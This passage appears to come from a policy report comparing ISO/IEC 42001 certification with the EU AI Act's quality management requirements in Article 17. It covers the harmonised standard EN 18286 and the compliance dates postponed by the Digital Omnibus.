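Surve and colleagues also apply their method to an accident in October 2023, when another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi stopped, then made a programmed move to the roadside with the pedestrian still underneath. It had lost track of the pedestrian, its software chose the wrong response, and remote staff could not intervene in time. Investigators also criticised how the company communicated about the incident and reported it. Better management might have improved the reporting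 and perhaps the remote supervision, but only technical work could have corrected the software. The case can't show what a certificate would have changed, because ISO/IEC 42001 came out two months later.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) reaches a similar view from the legal side. Its example is an invented company whose software reads chest X-rays and, in some clinics, books follow-up tests without a doctor. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would satisfy a distributor who asks for good governance, and could serve in court as evidence that the company took care. It would not settle whether the software should have been allowed to book the tests.

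The claim that a certificate is not sufficient is therefore fairly well supported, mostly by argument and by what the standard requires. A certificate may plausibly help, but this has hardly been tested. *CORTEX* (2025) cites two studies, one in logistics and one in clinical settings, that report gains in resilience, reputation and customer trust after organisations adopted ISO/IEC 42001. Reputation and trust can rise without any change in the product, and none of these outcomes is a count of errors or injuries. Chaturvedi and colleagues call the evidence on the standard's adoption thin, and find that researchers argue for most accountability mechanisms more often than they measure them.

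A convincing study would compare incidents at certified companies with incidents at similar companies without a certificate, ideally before and after certification. Otherwise, a lower incident rate might only reflect that careful companies are more likely to apply. If the estimates of a few hundred certificate holders are right, there are few companies to study, and most of them have held their certificates for less than two years.

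## Using the standard to comply with the EU AI Act

The proposed AI Act required every provider of a high-risk system to run a quality management system, a documented set of policies and procedures to ensure that its AI complies with the law. The draft standard described an AI management system, which is not formally the same thing, so Mock and colleagues had to judge whether a company that followed the draft would meet this requirement.

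In their summary, Mock and colleagues call the quality management system the "notable exception" to the draft's broad coverage of the proposed Act. In their conclusions, they say that the draft did address what the EU wanted from such a system, but without using the term. The two statements are consistent if the exception was mainly formal, meaning that a company following the draft would do most of what the law demanded under a different name. They advised clarifying the point with the regulators.

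*Management System Support for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* considered other management system standards insufficient for showing compliance with the Act because they had no impact assessment. On this view, even ISO 9001, a quality management standard, would have helped a provider less than the draft did.

### Article 17, element by element

The EU adopted the Act in June 2024 and kept the quality management system requirement in Article 17. Post-market monitoring moved from Article 61 to Article 72, and the reporting of serious incidents moved from Article 62 to Article 73.

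Article 17 applies to providers, broadly the companies that develop a high-risk AI system, or have one developed, and market it under their own name. An employer that only uses a recruitment tool it has bought does not need a quality management system under Article 17, though it can still obtain an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

Article 17 lists thirteen elements. The comparison below assumes that the organisation has adopted all the relevant controls in the published standard and that its certificate covers the high-risk system.

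| Element of Article 17 | What a certified organisation would have | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Strategy for regulatory compliance | A policy commitment to meet applicable requirements | A conformity assessment procedure, and rules for managing changes to the system |
| (b) Design and design verification | Documented requirements and design choices | Evidence that each design meets the Act's technical requirements |
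| (c) Development and quality control | Processes for responsible development | Quality checks tied to the same technical requirements |
| (d) Testing before, during and after development | Verification and validation measures | A set frequency for the tests |
| (e) Technical specifications and standards | Nothing specific | A list of the standards it applies, and another way to meet any requirement they leave out |
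| (f) Data management | Controls on the acquisition, quality, origin and preparation of data | Procedures for storage and retention, and the Act's checks for bias |
| (g) Risk management under Article 9 | Risk and impact assessments that consider individuals and society | A process for each system that reduces risks to health, safety and fundamental rights |
| (h) Post-market monitoring under Article 72 | Monitoring of systems in operation | A plan for collecting performance data throughout the system's life |
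| (i) Serious incidents under Article 73 | A plan for telling users about incidents | Reports to the authorities within legal deadlines |
| (j) Communication with authorities and others | Decisions on what to communicate, when and to whom | Procedures for dealing with regulators and conformity assessment bodies |
| (k) Record-keeping | Controlled documents and event logs | Technical documentation kept for ten years |
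| (l) Resources, including security of supply | Records of data, tools, computing power and staff, and controls on suppliers | Measures in case a critical supplier drops out |
| (m) Accountability | Assigned roles and responsibilities | Responsibility for each of the other twelve elements |

Design, development, testing, data, records, resources and accountability are largely in place. Risk management, monitoring and communication need more work. The compliance strategy, the list of technical standards and the reporting of serious incidents are mostly missing. These three depend on a particular law, and an international standard must also work for users who are not subject to EU law.

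If the provider of the recruitment tool discovers that the tool discriminates against applicants, it would follow its plan under the published standard and inform the employers who use the tool. Under the Act, a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights is also a serious incident, which Article 73, as adopted in 2024, normally requires the provider to report to the authorities within 15 days. A provider that has planned only for informing employers could easily miss that deadline.

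The study's claim holds up fairly well for the parts of Article 17 that deal with building and running AI, but less well for risk management, where the Act is stricter about what a provider must achieve.

### The official answer

In January 2024, it still seemed possible that the EU would simply accept the international standard. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) expected the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as a harmonised standard. In October 2024, the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) wrote that Europe could adopt ISO and IEC work on AI, and that writing a standard from scratch can take a long time.

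The European Commission requests harmonised standards, and once the EU's Official Journal cites one, a system that complies with it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that an authority then has to disprove conformity. A provider may still use another standard, or none, but it then has to show how its system meets the requirements.

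DLA Piper was half right. ISO/IEC 42001 now has a European edition, but its adoption did not make it a harmonised standard under the Act. Danish Standards, which runs the secretariat of the European committee on AI standards, said in a webinar that ISO/IEC 42001 would not give a presumption of conformity, but that a separate European standard based on it would.

The European Commission says the "goals and definitions" of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system the Act requires. It also says it prefers international standards and requests new ones only where the existing ones do not fit the law, so its rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 was considered. This answers the question Mock and colleagues wanted to put to the regulators, since it shows that the difference was more than a missing name.

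### The European quality management standard

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *prEN 18286* (October 2025) defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, including those that protect health, safety and fundamental rights. This differs from ISO 9001, where, according to a note in the draft, quality includes what customers expect. The draft's quality objectives are measurable goals for meeting the legal requirements throughout a system's life, whereas under ISO/IEC 42001 an organisation chooses its own AI objectives.

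The draft has sections on most of what a certified organisation would lack, including a compliance strategy, changes to AI systems, post-market monitoring and serious incidents. It also gives fundamental rights much more attention than ISO/IEC 42001 does, and an annex describes how to consult interested parties about them. The draft suggests checking whether measures against risks to these rights work by consulting affected people or groups that represent them, testing in real-world conditions, and having independent experts review the system.

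CEN and CENELEC adopted the final version, EN 18286:2026, on 12 July 2026, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. StandICT.eu's scope summary, *Artificial intelligence*, says the standard is mainly for organisations in any sector that put high-risk systems on the market or into service. Quality management is only one of the ten areas in which the Commission has requested standards, so CEN-CENELEC's announcement, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), overstates the standard's effect when it claims that it "changes everything".

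The Official Journal has cited EN 18286 through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and the standard has applied as a harmonised standard since 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It was then the only harmonised standard for the Act, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated on 21 October 2026. The others were still in development, including the standard on risk management, which was out for comment as a draft in May, as the title page of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows. A provider can therefore use a harmonised standard to set up its quality management system, but not for the risk management that Article 17 requires as part of that system.

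It is also unclear whether the citation gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17. In its request for standards, the European Commission ties the presumption only to Articles 9 to 15, which contain the technical requirements for high-risk systems. However, a 2026 amendment to the Act refers to a presumption that also covers providers' obligations, which include Article 17. Either way, following EN 18286 should be strong evidence of a proper quality management system.

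Harmonised standards have more legal weight than ordinary ones, so it matters who can see how committees write them. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make this process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### When the duties apply

Providers originally had until 2 August 2026 to comply with the rules on high-risk AI. CEN and CENELEC missed a deadline of April 2025 for the standards, and then an extended deadline of August 2025. The EU responded by postponing the rules, giving the late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities as its reasons. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets two new dates:

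- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in sensitive areas such as recruitment and credit scoring
- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices

As of December 2026, no provider has to have an Article 17 system. Some will not need one even after these dates, because a provider that put a model of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design.

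The amendment also makes Article 17 easier for smaller companies to comply with. Providers may implement the thirteen elements in proportion to their size, as long as they keep the rigour and protection that the Act requires. All small and medium-sized enterprises may now use a simplified form of the quality management system, which was previously open only to microenterprises.

The European Union dropped its plan for a compulsory post-market monitoring template. Instead, the Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first deadline. A company that waits for the template before designing its monitoring would have little time.

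Whether an outside body checks the quality management system depends on the product. Providers of most stand-alone systems, including recruitment tools, verify their own compliance with Article 17. For AI in regulated products, the amended Act makes the quality management system part of the product's conformity assessment. The provider can add the Article 17 elements to the quality management system its industry's rules already require. A maker of medical software, for example, would normally add them to its existing quality management system for medical devices.

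### A useful base or the wrong target?

Starting with ISO/IEC 42001 is practical because a certified provider already has trained staff, assigned responsibilities, internal audits and a routine for correcting mistakes, and the Act requires much of this. The European draft takes many of its management terms from ISO's common template for management system standards. An annex maps the draft's clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, so a certified company can see which parts it can reuse.

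*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* develops this case furthest. In it, Vinod Dhiman sorts the roles, risk concepts, controls and types of evidence in the Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and a voluntary American framework for AI risk into eight areas of governance. He concludes that a company can use one library of controls and one body of evidence for all three, and illustrates this with a credit-scoring system and a system that supports clinical decisions. For instance, a bias test on the credit-scoring system could go into both the certification audit and the company's file for the regulator. The savings are plausible but have not been measured, because the method has not been tried over time in real companies.

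The published ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to consider the consequences for individuals and commit to meeting applicable requirements. A company can also build its management system around the objective of complying with the Act. It is therefore unfair to the published standard to object only that it is designed around an organisation's own objectives, while the Act is designed to protect health, safety and fundamental rights.

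The standard lets a company's management set its own criteria for acceptable risk, whereas Article 9 of the Act requires the provider to eliminate or reduce risks as far as technically feasible through the system's design and development. In the recruitment example, better data and retraining are technically feasible, so the provider could not refuse them merely because compensation is cheaper.

The law firm Freshfields compared the Act with ISO/IEC 42001 and found that each has requirements the other lacks. The Act bans some practices outright, such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 only requires an organisation to find out whether such bans apply to it. The standard also requires top management to adopt an AI policy and show leadership, and Freshfields found no equivalent in the Act.

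Dhiman also warns against relying too heavily on tables that pair clauses of the standard with articles of the Act, because readers may conclude that one can replace the other. The Act's duties apply to putting a system on the market and using it, however mature the company's management is. The warning applies to any comparison with Article 17, since good data controls do not establish that the data used for a particular recruitment tool meet the Act's requirements.

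ISO/IEC 42001 is a reasonable base for a company that already has the certificate or needs it for customers outside Europe. It can keep its existing processes and use EN 18286 to add the legally required ones it lacks. A company that only wants to sell a high-risk system in the EU would do better to start with EN 18286.
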